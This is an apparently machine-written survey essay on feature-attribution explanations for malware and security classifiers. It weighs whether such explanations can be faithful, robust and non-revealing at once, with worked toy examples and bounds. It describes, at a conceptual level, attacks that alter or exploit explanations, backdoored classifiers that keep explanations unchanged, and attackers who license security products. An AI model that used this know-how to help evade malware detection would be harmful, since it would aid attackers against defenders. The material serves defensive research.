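# Can explanations of security classifiers be faithful, robust and non-revealing at once?

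## Explanations attached to security verdicts, and what attackers want from them

Much security software now relies on a machine-learning classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to distinguish malicious files, network connections or web pages from harmless ones. The classifier returns a score, which the software turns into a verdict. A verdict alone gives the person who has to act on it little information, so vendors and researchers often attach an explanation. The most common kind, also called an attribution, lists a number for each feature, or measured property, of the input, such as the size of a file section. Each number is meant to measure how much that feature contributed to that particular verdict.

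*Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (Aboelmagd, Ahasan and colleagues, 2026) includes such a list for a ransomware file that the paper's detector flagged. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data and demands payment. A chart shows the eight most influential features as bars, red for those that move the score towards ransomware and blue for those that move it towards harmless. The score is the sum of a base value and the contributions of all the features, and it can be above or below zero. The dominant bar for this file is cryptographic constants, which are numbers found in code that encrypts data. The range of system functions the file imports and the pattern of its machine instructions add some support, while a few features slightly lower the score. A second chart covers a legitimate encryption program. That program also shows signs of cryptography,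 but its regular imports, ordinary instruction pattern and valid code signature outweigh them. By comparing the charts, an analyst can check that the alarm is based on something ransomware would actually do.

Commercial consoles offer looser versions of the same thing. The one documented in Sophos' *Process details* shows the analyst a reputation score from red to green and compares the file's imports, text strings and cryptographic constants with those of millions of known good and known bad files. A "Clean and block" command then removes the file from every device that has it. ReversingLabs, a malware-analysis company, marks each indicator as a strong sign of malice or a contributing factor. Some vendors now provide written explanations. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Label* (2025) describes a system that writes a paragraph about what a program appears to do. In one case, the company's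 detector had flagged a two-year-old file that only about 6% of the vendors on VirusTotal, a shared scanning service, considered malicious. By the company's own account, the written explanation helped its team decide that the detector was right.

### How the explanations are made

Security software represents a file as a list of features x = (x1, …, xd), and flags the file when the classifier's score f(x) passes a threshold. The gradient of f at x is a list of d slopes, where the slope for feature i is the rate at which the score changes when xi changes slightly and the other features stay fixed.

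**Input gradients** explain a score by listing its slope with respect to each feature, with no further processing. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) give them as a simple, intuitive example in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*. However, they can miss features that matter. If a score rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the feature gets no credit for the score it produced.

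**Integrated Gradients** repairs this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, pick a neutral baseline input x′ (for images, a black picture), walk in a straight line from x′ to x, and add up the gradients on the way:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

The contributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′), so every bit of the difference in score has an owner.

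**SHAP** borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff among players. Features join one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's credit is the average change in the score when it joins:

φi = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S have known values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, for a given v, this is the only additive attribution with three properties they considered desirable, including that the credits sum to the score. The number of sets in the exact sum doubles with each added feature, so in practice software samples the sets or uses a shortcut for a particular type of model.

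SHAP matters more than gradient methods for much of real malware detection. CrowdStrike (2019) described a file classifier with thousands of features, built from gradient-boosted trees (a large collection of small decision trees), and explained it with SHAP. The score of such a model changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless as an explanation.

**LIME** makes many altered copies of the input, typically by blanking out some of its features, and gets the classifier's score for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and the model's coefficients serve as the explanation. Aboelmagd and colleagues apply it to recordings of a program as it runs. In one case, the largest coefficient (0.431) was for a single time slot, and a second fit gave a coefficient of 0.631 to a single hardware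 register, so the analyst had both a time and a location.

**Grad-CAM** works only on convolutional neural networks, the kind common in image recognition, whose inner layers keep a rough map of the input. It weights each inner map by the gradient of the score with respect to that map, then sums the maps into a heat map. In security, it can be used on networks that process a file's bytes as an image.

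A **counterfactual explanation** gives a nearby input that would have received a different verdict, rather than a list of numbers. For a flagged file, that means a similar file the classifier would have let through. Baniecki and Biecek remark that counterfactuals are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, but differ in purpose.

These methods can disagree about the same file even when none of them contains an error. For the score min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller value, while the Shapley rule gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, concede that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective. The baseline matters as much as the method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026)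 gives the example of the score x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly from the baseline (0, 0) but gives it all to x2 from the baseline (1, 0). For malware, *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) lists the choices an analyst makes before computing SHAP values, including what to substitute for a "missing" feature and which files to use as background. An adversary might want to learn any of these choices.

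### Who reads them, and what can go wrong

The vendor trains the classifier and decides what the console displays. The customer, usually an organisation, runs the product on its own machines. The analyst, who may work for either, reads the alerts. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) sorts the people who use explanations in computer security into model users, model designers and adversaries. These categories are sensible, but they can overlap, because an adversary can become a user by paying for the product.

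Some attackers get access to security products themselves. According to SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target*, a security vendor's account of attacks on itself, the Nitrogen ransomware group poses as an existing company, using lookalike domains and email addresses, and buys genuine licences for security products, mostly from small resellers that do little to check buyers. Leaked messages from another group, Black Basta, show its operators trying out several vendors' products before launching attacks. Others rent access to security products through services that test malware against them, though these services may not include the full console.

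SentinelOne mostly describes people finding out whether their malware gets caught and how to switch the product off, and none of this is evidence of an attacker mining explanations. But a licence normally includes a console, and anyone with access to it sees what the vendor shows honest customers. Hiding explanations from the console would not be enough, because LIME and the general form of SHAP need only the classifier's inputs and scores, so anyone who can submit files and read scores can compute the explanations themselves.

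*A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, is organised around the distinction between attacks that change the explanation and attacks that use it, which cause quite different harms.

An attacker may change an explanation to mislead the analyst who reads it. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) give the example of an analyst who wants a sound explanation before taking down a website that the classifier has correctly flagged. If the attacker can make the explanation look like nonsense, or like the explanation of a harmless site, the analyst may dismiss the alert and leave the site up. How often this would work depends on how much analysts rely on explanations, and the evidence on that is mixed. Smith and co-authors, in a study of explanation tools for security analysts, found that the tools raised trust but saw little use and did not make the analysts'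 decisions more accurate. Higher trust without better judgment makes analysts easier to mislead with a false explanation, but the attack is less likely to work on those who rarely look at explanations.

An attacker who uses the explanation needs it to be accurate. If the chart for the flagged ransomware is accurate, it shows its author that the cryptographic constants contributed much more to the verdict than the imports did. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, survey three further uses: copying the model, determining whether a particular record was in its training data, and reconstructing someone's private input from the accompanying explanation. They also distinguish the caller who submits an input, the data subject whom the input concerns, and the adversary, since the victim of a stolen explanation may be a customer who only asked for one.

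The harms also differ in what the attacker needs. Pachl and colleagues observe that most published attacks that change explanations assume knowledge of the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method, which suggests that the attackers would be developers or insiders. However, Baniecki and Biecek list later methods that don't need access to the model. An attacker who wants to read a truthful explanation needs only a licence for the product.

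### Where an attacker can interfere

Explanation-aware attacks alter an explanation, or keep it unchanged while altering the verdict. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* sorts them by whether the adversary controls the input, the model, or the whole system.

An adversary who controls only the input replaces x with a changed version x̃, subject to some limit on the change. For images, the limit is usually a distance, d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, small enough that nobody notices the change. This limit suits programs poorly, because analysts don't inspect a program's bytes by eye and the real restriction is that the altered malware must still run and do its job. Noppel and Wressnegger describe limits that suit programs better, such as letting the adversary change only certain features or requiring the same change to every input.

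An adversary who controls the model can change its explanations by altering its weights or replacing it. To pass testing before deployment, the new model must be about as accurate as the original or give the same verdicts on nearly all inputs. The nastier variants are backdoors, in which the model behaves normally until an input carries a secret trigger. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish three kinds. In the first, the trigger changes only the explanation. In the second, it changes the verdict and produces a misleading explanation as a decoy. In the third, "full disguise", it changes the verdict but leaves the explanation as it was, so an analyst who checks the explanation finds no sign of trouble. An attacker without access to the model might instead poison its training data, since malware vendors train on files that strangers wrote. Noppel and Wressnegger consider it still an open question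 whether poisoning is practical for attacks on explanations.

An adversary who controls the whole system also controls the explanation method, and this adversary may be the operator. The aim is typically to hide that a model decides on grounds its owner would rather not admit. Mia and Pritom describe one way to do this, which exploits the fact that the altered copies of an input that LIME and SHAP generate tend not to look like real data. A detector spots these copies and sends them to an unbiased model, while real inputs go to the biased one, so the explanation doesn't reveal the bias.

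An attacker posing as a customer can change only the input. For a product sold to strangers, the everyday worries are therefore crafted files and attackers reading the explanations. Tampering with the model or the explainer requires an insider, a poisoned source of training files or a dishonest vendor.

### Two neighbouring files

A very small classifier is enough to make the difficulties visible. Let x1 and x2 be two signs of malware, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be the larger of the two:

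f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2)

This is a reasonable rule for an alarm, since one strong sign is enough. The files A = (1.00, 0.99) and B = (0.99, 1.00) differ by 0.01 in each feature. Both score 1.00, so they get the same verdict whatever the threshold.

Where x1 is the larger value, as at A, f equals x1 and its gradient is (1, 0). At B, x2 is larger and the gradient is (0, 1). f has a crease along the line x1 = x2, which passes between the two files, so it has no gradient there. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the max functions inside ordinary neural networks cause the same problem for gradient-based methods.

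An analyst holding file A would want an explanation that is faithful (true to the classifier), robust (hard for an adversary to manipulate) and non-revealing (of little help in copying or evading the classifier). Can one explanation be all three, and how could anyone show this?

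## Fidelity: what an explanation should be true of

An explanation is faithful when it describes the classifier accurately. It might describe the classifier's slope at the file in question, its scores on similar files, or its score on the file after half the features are blanked out. Researchers have built fidelity measures on each of these, and the measures can disagree. They disagree, for example, on the file A = (1.00, 0.99) when the classifier's score is max(x1, x2).

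### Measures that disagree about one file

**Gradient matching** compares the explanation with the classifier's gradient. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, write the loss for explanations E of a set of inputs x as

L_grad = Σ over x of ‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖²

The gradient at A is (1, 0), so an explanation that gives x1 all the credit has a loss of zero, while an equal split, (0.5, 0.5), has a loss of 0.5. But this gradient holds only in a strip 0.01 wide. An analyst who reads (1, 0) will conclude that x1 drives the alarm and x2 is irrelevant, yet if the malware's author removes x1, the score drops only to 0.99, because x2 takes over.

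**Function matching** measures how well a linear formula reproduces the score over a whole neighbourhood, which is the idea behind LIME:

L_fit = average over z near x of ( f(z) − c − w · z )²

If the neighbourhood is all files with both values between 0.9 and 1, the best formula has weights w = (0.5, 0.5) and a small constant c, and it typically misses the true score by about 0.012. The gradient amounts to the formula "score = x1", which misses by about 0.029. The equal split therefore describes the neighbourhood more accurately, though it gives the wrong slope at A. Tadesse and colleagues also list a looser version that only checks whether w · x equals f(x) at the file being explained. At A, the weights (0, 1.01) pass that check almost exactly, even though they give x1 no weight.

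**Deletion tests** blank out features in decreasing order of credit and record the score after each step. With d features, the result is the average

D = 1/(d + 1) · Σ from k = 0 to d of f(x with its top k features blanked)

A good explanation should make the score fall quickly as features are removed, so a low D is better. **Insertion tests** start from a blank input and restore the features with the most credit first, so the score should rise quickly. As Sarpong and Commey observe, neither test needs a human to mark the right answer. At A, with 0 as the blank value, removing x1 first gives scores of 1.00, 0.99 and 0, and removing x2 first gives 1.00, 1.00 and 0. The averages are nearly equal, at 0.663 and 0.667. Only the order of the features counts, so (1, 0) and (0.51, 0.49) get the same result.

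Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, found a formula that covers much of this ground. Let I be a random change to the input. Their infidelity is

INFD = E over I of [ ( I · E(x) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

This is the average squared gap between the change in score that the explanation predicts and the change that happens. The catch is that someone has to choose the distribution of I. Yeh and colleagues proved that different choices make different well-known methods optimal. Applied to A, with 0 as the blank value, their results give:

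| Changes used to judge the explanation | Credit for x1 and x2 with the least infidelity |
|---|---|
| Tiny changes to one feature at a time | (1, 0), the gradient |
| One feature at a time set to 0 | (0.01, 0), called occlusion |
| Random groups of features set to 0, with the Shapley rule's weights | (0.505, 0.495), the Shapley value |

The credit for x1 varies a hundredfold, and nobody has made a mistake. The rows are right about different sets of altered files.

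### Whether the tests can be trusted

Deletion and insertion are the most popular tests of fidelity, but recent work has criticised them. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and varied only what replaced the deleted pixels. They tried eleven replacements, including noise, a flat colour and a local average. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed with the replacement, so the choice of replacement partly determines which method scores best.

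Their proofs show that the most faithful explanation method depends on how the tester alters features even in a linear model, so the problem doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's score by the feature's weight times its value, so the best deletion order ranks features by that product. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all produce this ranking. Adding random noise to a feature instead changes the score by an amount that depends on its weight but not its value, so the plain gradient is optimal.

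Insertion rankings were much steadier in Picard and colleagues' image experiments, but the insertion test largely measures how the classifier handles strange inputs. Because the test starts from a blank picture, about 80% of the score came from inputs that were out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the model had trained on. Among the usual replacements for removed pixels, those that removed information well also produced the strangest images. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement tailored to each model, an image generated to activate none of the features the model uses for its final decision, and it did better on both counts. A malware tester would have to find an equivalent for file features, because setting a file's import count to zero while keeping its list of imported functions describes a file that cannot exist.

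*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports the odder result that, with random values as replacements, SHAP and a related method called MAPLE had lower average insertion scores than a random ordering of the features. SHAP may have been worse than chance on those datasets, or the test may have been broken, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

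Fidelity tests can also be circular. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, point out that some tests work so much like the explainer they evaluate that they mostly measure the resemblance between the two. For example, LIME perturbs inputs and measures how the model's output changes, and so do the tests that favour it. The problem is worse when an explainer is designed to do well on a test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises image explanations directly for the insertion score minus the deletion score. Its evaluation uses two kinds of replacement because the scores are sensitive to such settings. This is a sensible precaution, but a high score is weaker evidence of fidelity when the explainer was optimised for that test.

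### Plausible explanations and old explanations

An analyst who sees cryptographic constants at the top of a chart explaining why a file was classified as ransomware will probably accept the explanation. Her approval shows that the explanation is plausible, meaning it matches what a person expects, but not that the classifier used those constants. The classifier may have learned to flag files by an accident of its training set, such as a compiler that most of the malware samples shared. The plausible explanation would then be false, and a faithful one would cite the compiler, even if that looked absurd to the analyst.

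People are bad at judging by eye whether an explanation is true of the model. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) recounts earlier checks on image models in which several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, produced much the same pictures after researchers scrambled the model's weights or its training labels. The paper's own experiments used images made of two blocks in random positions, one with a handwritten digit that determined the class and one with a meaningless pattern. The gradients of ordinary models highlighted both blocks, while those of models that had undergone plain adversarial training highlighted only the digit. Adversarial training changed the model so that its slopes point where a person would look. It did not make the explanations more faithful, because a gradient always gives the model's slope exactly.

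A faithful explanation can also be useless. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives the example of an "explanation" that only repeats the score. It depends on the model and the input and contains nothing made up, but it adds nothing to the score.

After a classifier is hardened, fidelity can also be confused with similarity to the original model's explanations. A vendor that retrains a model to resist attacks can easily check the new explanations against the old ones. Manna and Sett do something like this for chest X-ray classifiers trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. Their Privacy Invariance Score is the similarity between the private model's explanation and the original's, for inputs on which both give the same verdict. They adopt it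 partly because they doubt that anyone can measure faithfulness reliably. But the score measures how far explanations have drifted, and if the new model reaches its verdicts differently, truthful explanations of it will drift. A vendor that kept displaying the old model's explanations next to the new model's verdicts would then show no drift, even though the explanations were false.

### What an attribution cannot tell an analyst

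An analyst may want to know whether the classifier's score would rise or fall if one feature of a file increased slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that she can't reliably infer the answer from the attributions of a large family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

The family has two defining properties. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the score and the average score over a baseline:

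Σ φi(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

For SHAP, the baseline here is the set of background files. A method is linear if the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. The theorem also needs a moderately rich class of possible models, including ones that behave in any chosen way near x and take other values further away. Piecewise linear networks with many pieces can do this. The baseline must also extend outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.

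"No better than random guessing" has an exact meaning here. Treat the analyst's reading as a test with a yes-or-no answer. Its sensitivity is the probability that she answers yes when yes is true, for the least favourable model in the class. Its specificity is the probability that she answers no when no is true, again for the least favourable model. Somebody who ignores the explanation and says yes with probability q has sensitivity q and specificity 1 − q. The theorem is that every rule for turning the attribution into an answer satisfies

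specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so a rule that catches 90% of the true cases can be sure of clearing at most 10% of the false ones.

An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Take the input 0.5 and the baseline 0, and let two models both score 0.1 at the baseline and 0.6 at the input. The first model's score climbs steeply and then is falling at the input, while the second's climbs more slowly and is still rising there. Completeness requires the same attribution for both, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the analyst can't use it to tell the models apart. If she answers that the score is rising at the input with probability q, she is right about the second model with probability q and about the first with probability 1 − q.

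In general, one can keep a model fixed near x and raise or lower its output far away, which changes the baseline average and can therefore set a feature's credit to any value. Because credit is linear in the model, the same construction works for many features. If the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's credit can be changed without changing the others, since both methods give no credit to a feature that a function ignores.

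Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to three common tasks: describing how a model behaves near an input, checking whether it relies on a spurious feature, and recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a different verdict. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and they prove that it can be used to answer questions about a small enough neighbourhood, which at A means 0.01.

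Their simple remedy is to decide what you want to know, then run the model on altered inputs. For example, if scores above 0.95 trigger an alarm, halving x1 would not clear file A, because f(0.50, 0.99) = 0.99. Reducing both features to 0.90 would clear it, because the score would fall to 0.90. Less clear-cut questions take many runs, and more if the analyst wants greater certainty. These runs take little compute for a tree-based classifier reading a table of features, but they are impractical if every evaluation means running a program in a sandbox.

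### How far the theorem reaches

An obvious objection is that the theorem concerns the worst model in a class, which nobody deploys. Training produces one model, presumably better behaved than the pair in the proof. The *Mindful Modeler* post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues more generally that a scenario in which a method misleads doesn't show that the method does more harm than good. For linear and additive models, SHAP values match the model's own coefficients and curves, and the writer reports, from admittedly anecdotal experience, that different methods usually give a coherent picture.

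In experiments on networks trained on tabular and image data, Bilodeau and colleagues also found cases in which complete and linear methods did no better than guessing. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examined recourse for 23,459 people who had received an adverse prediction from a gradient-boosted tree model. The data were generic tabular data, but CrowdStrike's file classifier is the same type of model. Fewer than 7% of the explanations highlighted even one feature that the person could change, in a consistent and intuitive direction, to get a better outcome. The explanations seem to have been fair accounts of the scores but bad advice.

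Attributions can also fail on simple models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models in which fixing feature 1 is enough to fix the prediction, yet feature 1 has a SHAP score of exactly 0. The same happens in a family of models whose output can't change abruptly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for methods that credit whole groups. Groups of correlated features are common in malware, where a program that encrypts files tends to import encryption functions too.

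Günther and colleagues' account seems the best way to think about this. They call an explanation informative if it strictly reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the verdict, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. Whether it does so depends on what the reader already knew. The gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model's slopes are known to be bounded and to change slowly. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees of limited depth. Neither result quite covers a boosted detector, because its many shallow trees can together be as intricate as one very deep tree. A vendor could make explanations more informative by disclosing how smooth or simple the classifier is, or by vouching that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood,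 though vouching for this can conflict with fidelity.

The theorem has a limited scope. It does not cover counterfactual explanations, which make a claim that can be checked with one query. It concerns a choice among models, so a vendor or an insider could exploit it directly, but the proof does not show that an attacker posing as a customer can find a file with a misleading explanation. It also applies only to a single attribution read by itself, so it does not limit what somebody might infer from thousands of them.

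### Naming the reference and the task

If the best explanation depends on the question, one might skip fidelity and measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Their method requires a list of possible actions, the possible true states, and a payoff for each combination, and it values an explanation by how much it raises the expected payoff. For an analyst, the actions might be quarantine and release, and the states malicious and harmless. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant gain in decision quality from explanations. It also proves that an ideal reasoner who already has the features and the verdict gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, so any benefit must come from compensating for human limits.

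Checking whether explanations help analysts make the right decision is a good test of a console but a poor substitute for measuring fidelity. An explanation might lead analysts to the right decision while being false about the classifier, and the vendor's engineers need a true one to work out what the classifier will miss next month. The kind of explanation people need also depends on their task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people auditing a model did better with faithful explanations, while people predicting its behaviour on new cases did better with robust ones.

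So a claim of fidelity should name the model, the changes to the input used as a reference, the value that stands in for a missing feature, and the question the reader wants answered. A claim about A could read "true of the deployed classifier, for removing one feature at a time by setting it to 0, on the question of whether any single removal would clear the file." The explanation (0.01, 0) meets that claim, and (1, 0) fails it badly. If the reference is instead changes smaller than 0.01, and the question is which feature the score is following, (1, 0) meets the claim and (0.01, 0) fails it badly. A vendor that hardens its explainer and switches from one reference to the other without saying so can report a gain in fidelity that did not occur.

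## Robustness, and why it can cost fidelity

If a classifier scores a file as max(x1, x2), a malware author who can change every feature by up to 0.01 can turn file A = (1.00, 0.99) into file B = (0.99, 1.00) without changing the score. The gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), though the program has hardly changed. A robust explainer would give the two files similar explanations. But both gradients are correct, so if fidelity is judged against the gradient, those explanations must be wrong for at least one file.

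### How far an explanation may move

Write E(x) for the explanation of an input x. The explainer is robust around x if

d′(E(x), E(x̃)) ≤ s whenever d(x, x̃) ≤ ε

The adversary may change the input by at most ε, and the explanation may change by at most s in response. A robustness claim means little without both limits and the distance measures used for them.

The L0 distance between two inputs is the number of features that differ, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest difference in any one feature. A and B are 2, 0.014 and 0.01 apart on these measures. An adversary who can change only one feature can't turn A into B, but one who can change every feature by up to 0.01 can.

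Straight-line distance, the obvious way to compare two explanations, is a poor guide to what an analyst notices. Moving from feature importances of (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) covers only 0.028 but reverses the order of the features, while moving from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0) covers 0.4 and leaves the order unchanged. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues object that such distances diverge from human perception, and they instead measure the stability of the k most important features. Their measure suits a console that charts only the top eight.

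### What the attacker wants to keep

An attacker may want to keep or change the verdict, and keep or change the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger name the combinations as follows (the examples are illustrations).

| Attack | Verdict | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Altered | Ignored | Ransomware passes as harmless, whatever its chart shows |
| Explanation-preserving | Altered | Kept | A file gets a new verdict, but someone watching explanations for signs of tampering sees nothing unusual |
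| Prediction-preserving | Kept | Altered | A phishing page stays flagged, for reasons that look absurd |
| Dual | Altered | Altered | Ransomware passes as harmless, with a chart like that of a real harmless program |

Keeping both the prediction and the explanation unchanged is not an attack. The prediction-only attack is the classic adversarial example. It involves no explanation, so only the other three attacks count as explanation-aware.

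Attacks that alter an explanation also differ in how specific their goal is. An untargeted attack pushes the explanation as far as possible from the original. A targeted attack aims for one chosen explanation, and Noppel and Wressnegger observe that using the explanation of a real input as the target guarantees that it looks plausible. An arbitrary target may be impossible to reach. For example, a method whose credits must sum to a nonzero difference in score cannot produce an explanation of all zeros. Other attacks fall in between, with a target that depends on the input, such as hiding the credit for whatever part the attacker changed. In the image version of this attack, the attacker may alter only a small patch. That patch would normally receive high credit, so the attacker penalises credit on it while crafting it. Someone who appends bytes to a malicious file would have the same reason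 to keep credit off those bytes.

### One word for several demands

Researchers often mean different things by robustness. Noppel and Wressnegger classify the definitions by which pairs of inputs they cover and how similar the explanations in each pair must be. A definition may cover all pairs, only nearby pairs, only pairs with the same verdict, or only nearby pairs with the same verdict. It may require the explanations to be identical, to differ by at most s, or to differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. This last requirement is called Lipschitz continuity, and K is the Lipschitz constant.

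Stricter notions of robustness imply weaker ones. If explanations of nearby inputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs, then explanations of inputs within ε of each other differ by at most Kε, so the explainer also meets the "at most s" notion with s = Kε. The converse is false, because Lipschitz continuity also requires explanations to converge as the inputs do. The gradient of max(x1, x2) is not Lipschitz for any K, since two files on opposite sides of the crease at x1 = x2 can be arbitrarily close while their gradients stay 1.414 apart. It does meet the "at most s" notion for s = 1.5, but that limit is too loose to be useful.

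Some of the strictest notions of robustness are useless. If every input must have the same explanation, the explanation can't describe anything about a particular input. If all inputs with the same verdict must share an explanation, it adds no information beyond the verdict. Requiring identical explanations only for nearby inputs also forces every input to have the same explanation, because small steps connect any two inputs and no step can change the explanation. This argument requires features that vary continuously, though. A feature that records whether a file imports a certain function jumps from 0 to 1, and no small step connects the two values.

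The literature does not use separate terms for these notions. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines attributional robustness by Lipschitz continuity around the input. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, two other groups use the same term for explanations that differ by at most a fixed amount among nearby inputs with the same verdict. Robustness around one input also differs from robustness everywhere. A limit ε that fits a file in a roomy part of the input space may be far too large for a file in a narrow part, and sometimes the only ε that fits all files is zero.

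It is harder to decide whether to cover pairs with different verdicts, because the notions of robustness conflict. The argument for leaving them out is that "why is this malicious?" and "why is this harmless?" deserve different answers. Leaving them out still protects against a prediction-preserving attacker, who keeps the verdict the same, but it doesn't limit how a dual attacker, who flips the verdict, can change the explanation. Covering all nearby pairs limits the dual attacker but helps the explanation-preserving attacker, who wants the explanation to stay the same when the verdict flips. Requiring a large change in the explanation whenever the verdict changes would expose the explanation-preserving attacker, but it would give an untargeted dual attacker the changed explanation he wants. So a vendor has to decide which attacker it expects before it can define robustness.

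*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) calls an explanation method robust if no adversarial change to the input can decouple the explanation from the prediction. The gradient meets this standard between A and B, since the score does follow x1 at A and x2 at B, so the definition appears to avoid the conflict between robustness and fidelity. It is close to fidelity under attack, which is probably what an analyst most needs. But it doesn't measure how much the explanation changes, so it would allow a truthful explanation that changes completely each time the malware's author recompiles.

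### The price for two neighbouring files

How much fidelity does a limit on movement cost? An elementary derivation gives a lower bound. Let g(A) and g(B) be the faithful explanations of two neighbouring files, by whatever reference the claim of fidelity names, and let D be the distance between them. The explainer shows E(A) and E(B), which may differ by at most s. By the triangle inequality, going from g(A) to g(B) by way of E(A) and E(B) can't be shorter than going directly:

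D ≤ ‖g(A) − E(A)‖ + ‖E(A) − E(B)‖ + ‖E(B) − g(B)‖

The middle term is at most s. The errors at A and B therefore add up to at least D − s, and the larger of them is at least

(D − s)/2

With the gradient as the reference, the faithful explanations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so D = √2 ≈ 1.414. If the explanation can move by at most s = 0.1 between the two files, at least one file gets an explanation that is wrong by 0.657 or more. The pair (0.535, 0.465) and (0.465, 0.535) achieves this up to rounding, so the bound can't be improved. An equal split for both files, which never moves, is wrong by 0.707, so allowing a movement of 0.1 improves fidelity very little.

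The derivation assumes nothing about the classifier and only one thing about the explainer, that it gives one answer per file. It also works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the number of features by which two top-eight lists differ. If the faithful charts of two neighbouring files differ in six of their eight bars, but the charts the explainer displays differ in only two, then at least one displayed chart has two or more bars that aren't in that file's faithful chart.

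D depends heavily on the reference. If fidelity means matching the Shapley value with (0, 0) as the baseline, the faithful explanations are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505). These are only 0.014 apart, so an explainer with s = 0.1 can show both without error. A vendor that displays SHAP values for this classifier therefore faces no conflict between A and B.

The conflict returns if the score changes in steps, as it does in a decision tree. Take a classifier that scores 1 if x1 or x2 exceeds 0.995, and 0 otherwise. Files A and B both still score 1. But only x1 exceeds 0.995 at A, so the Shapley value is (1, 0), and only x2 does at B, so it is (0, 1). D is 1.414 again. Boosted trees are common in malware detection, so this case matters more in practice than the crease in max(x1, x2).

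The bound does not show how many files have a neighbour with a large D. With a linear classifier no file does, because the classifier's slopes are the same everywhere. For other classifiers the number has to be measured, and an attacker needs only one such neighbour within reach of his own file.

### What smoothing costs

The standard way to steady a gradient is to average it over noisy copies of the input. This method, SmoothGrad, computes

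SG(x) = E over z of ∇f(x + z), with z drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the usual reason for averaging gradients over a neighbourhood, which is that the gradient can fluctuate sharply at small scales, so its value at one point is less informative than the average. The paper also shows that SmoothGrad is Lipschitz continuous, which makes it robust in one of the stricter senses.

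For the score max(x1, x2), the gradient at each noisy copy of the input gives all the credit to the larger feature. SmoothGrad's credit for x1 is therefore the probability that x1 is larger after noise is added. The credits at A and B are as follows.

| Noise σ | Explanation of A | Distance between the explanations of A and B | Error against the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.41 | 0.00 |
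| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.08 | 0.67 |

In every row the error equals (D − s)/2, where s is the distance in the third column. At this pair, SmoothGrad has the smallest error its robustness allows, because the example is symmetric.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that explanations of a non-robust model become strictly more robust when the model is composed with a kernel, which amounts to replacing its output with a weighted average over nearby inputs. They also argue that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more robust, whatever the model, and prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four neural-network architectures agreed with the theory.

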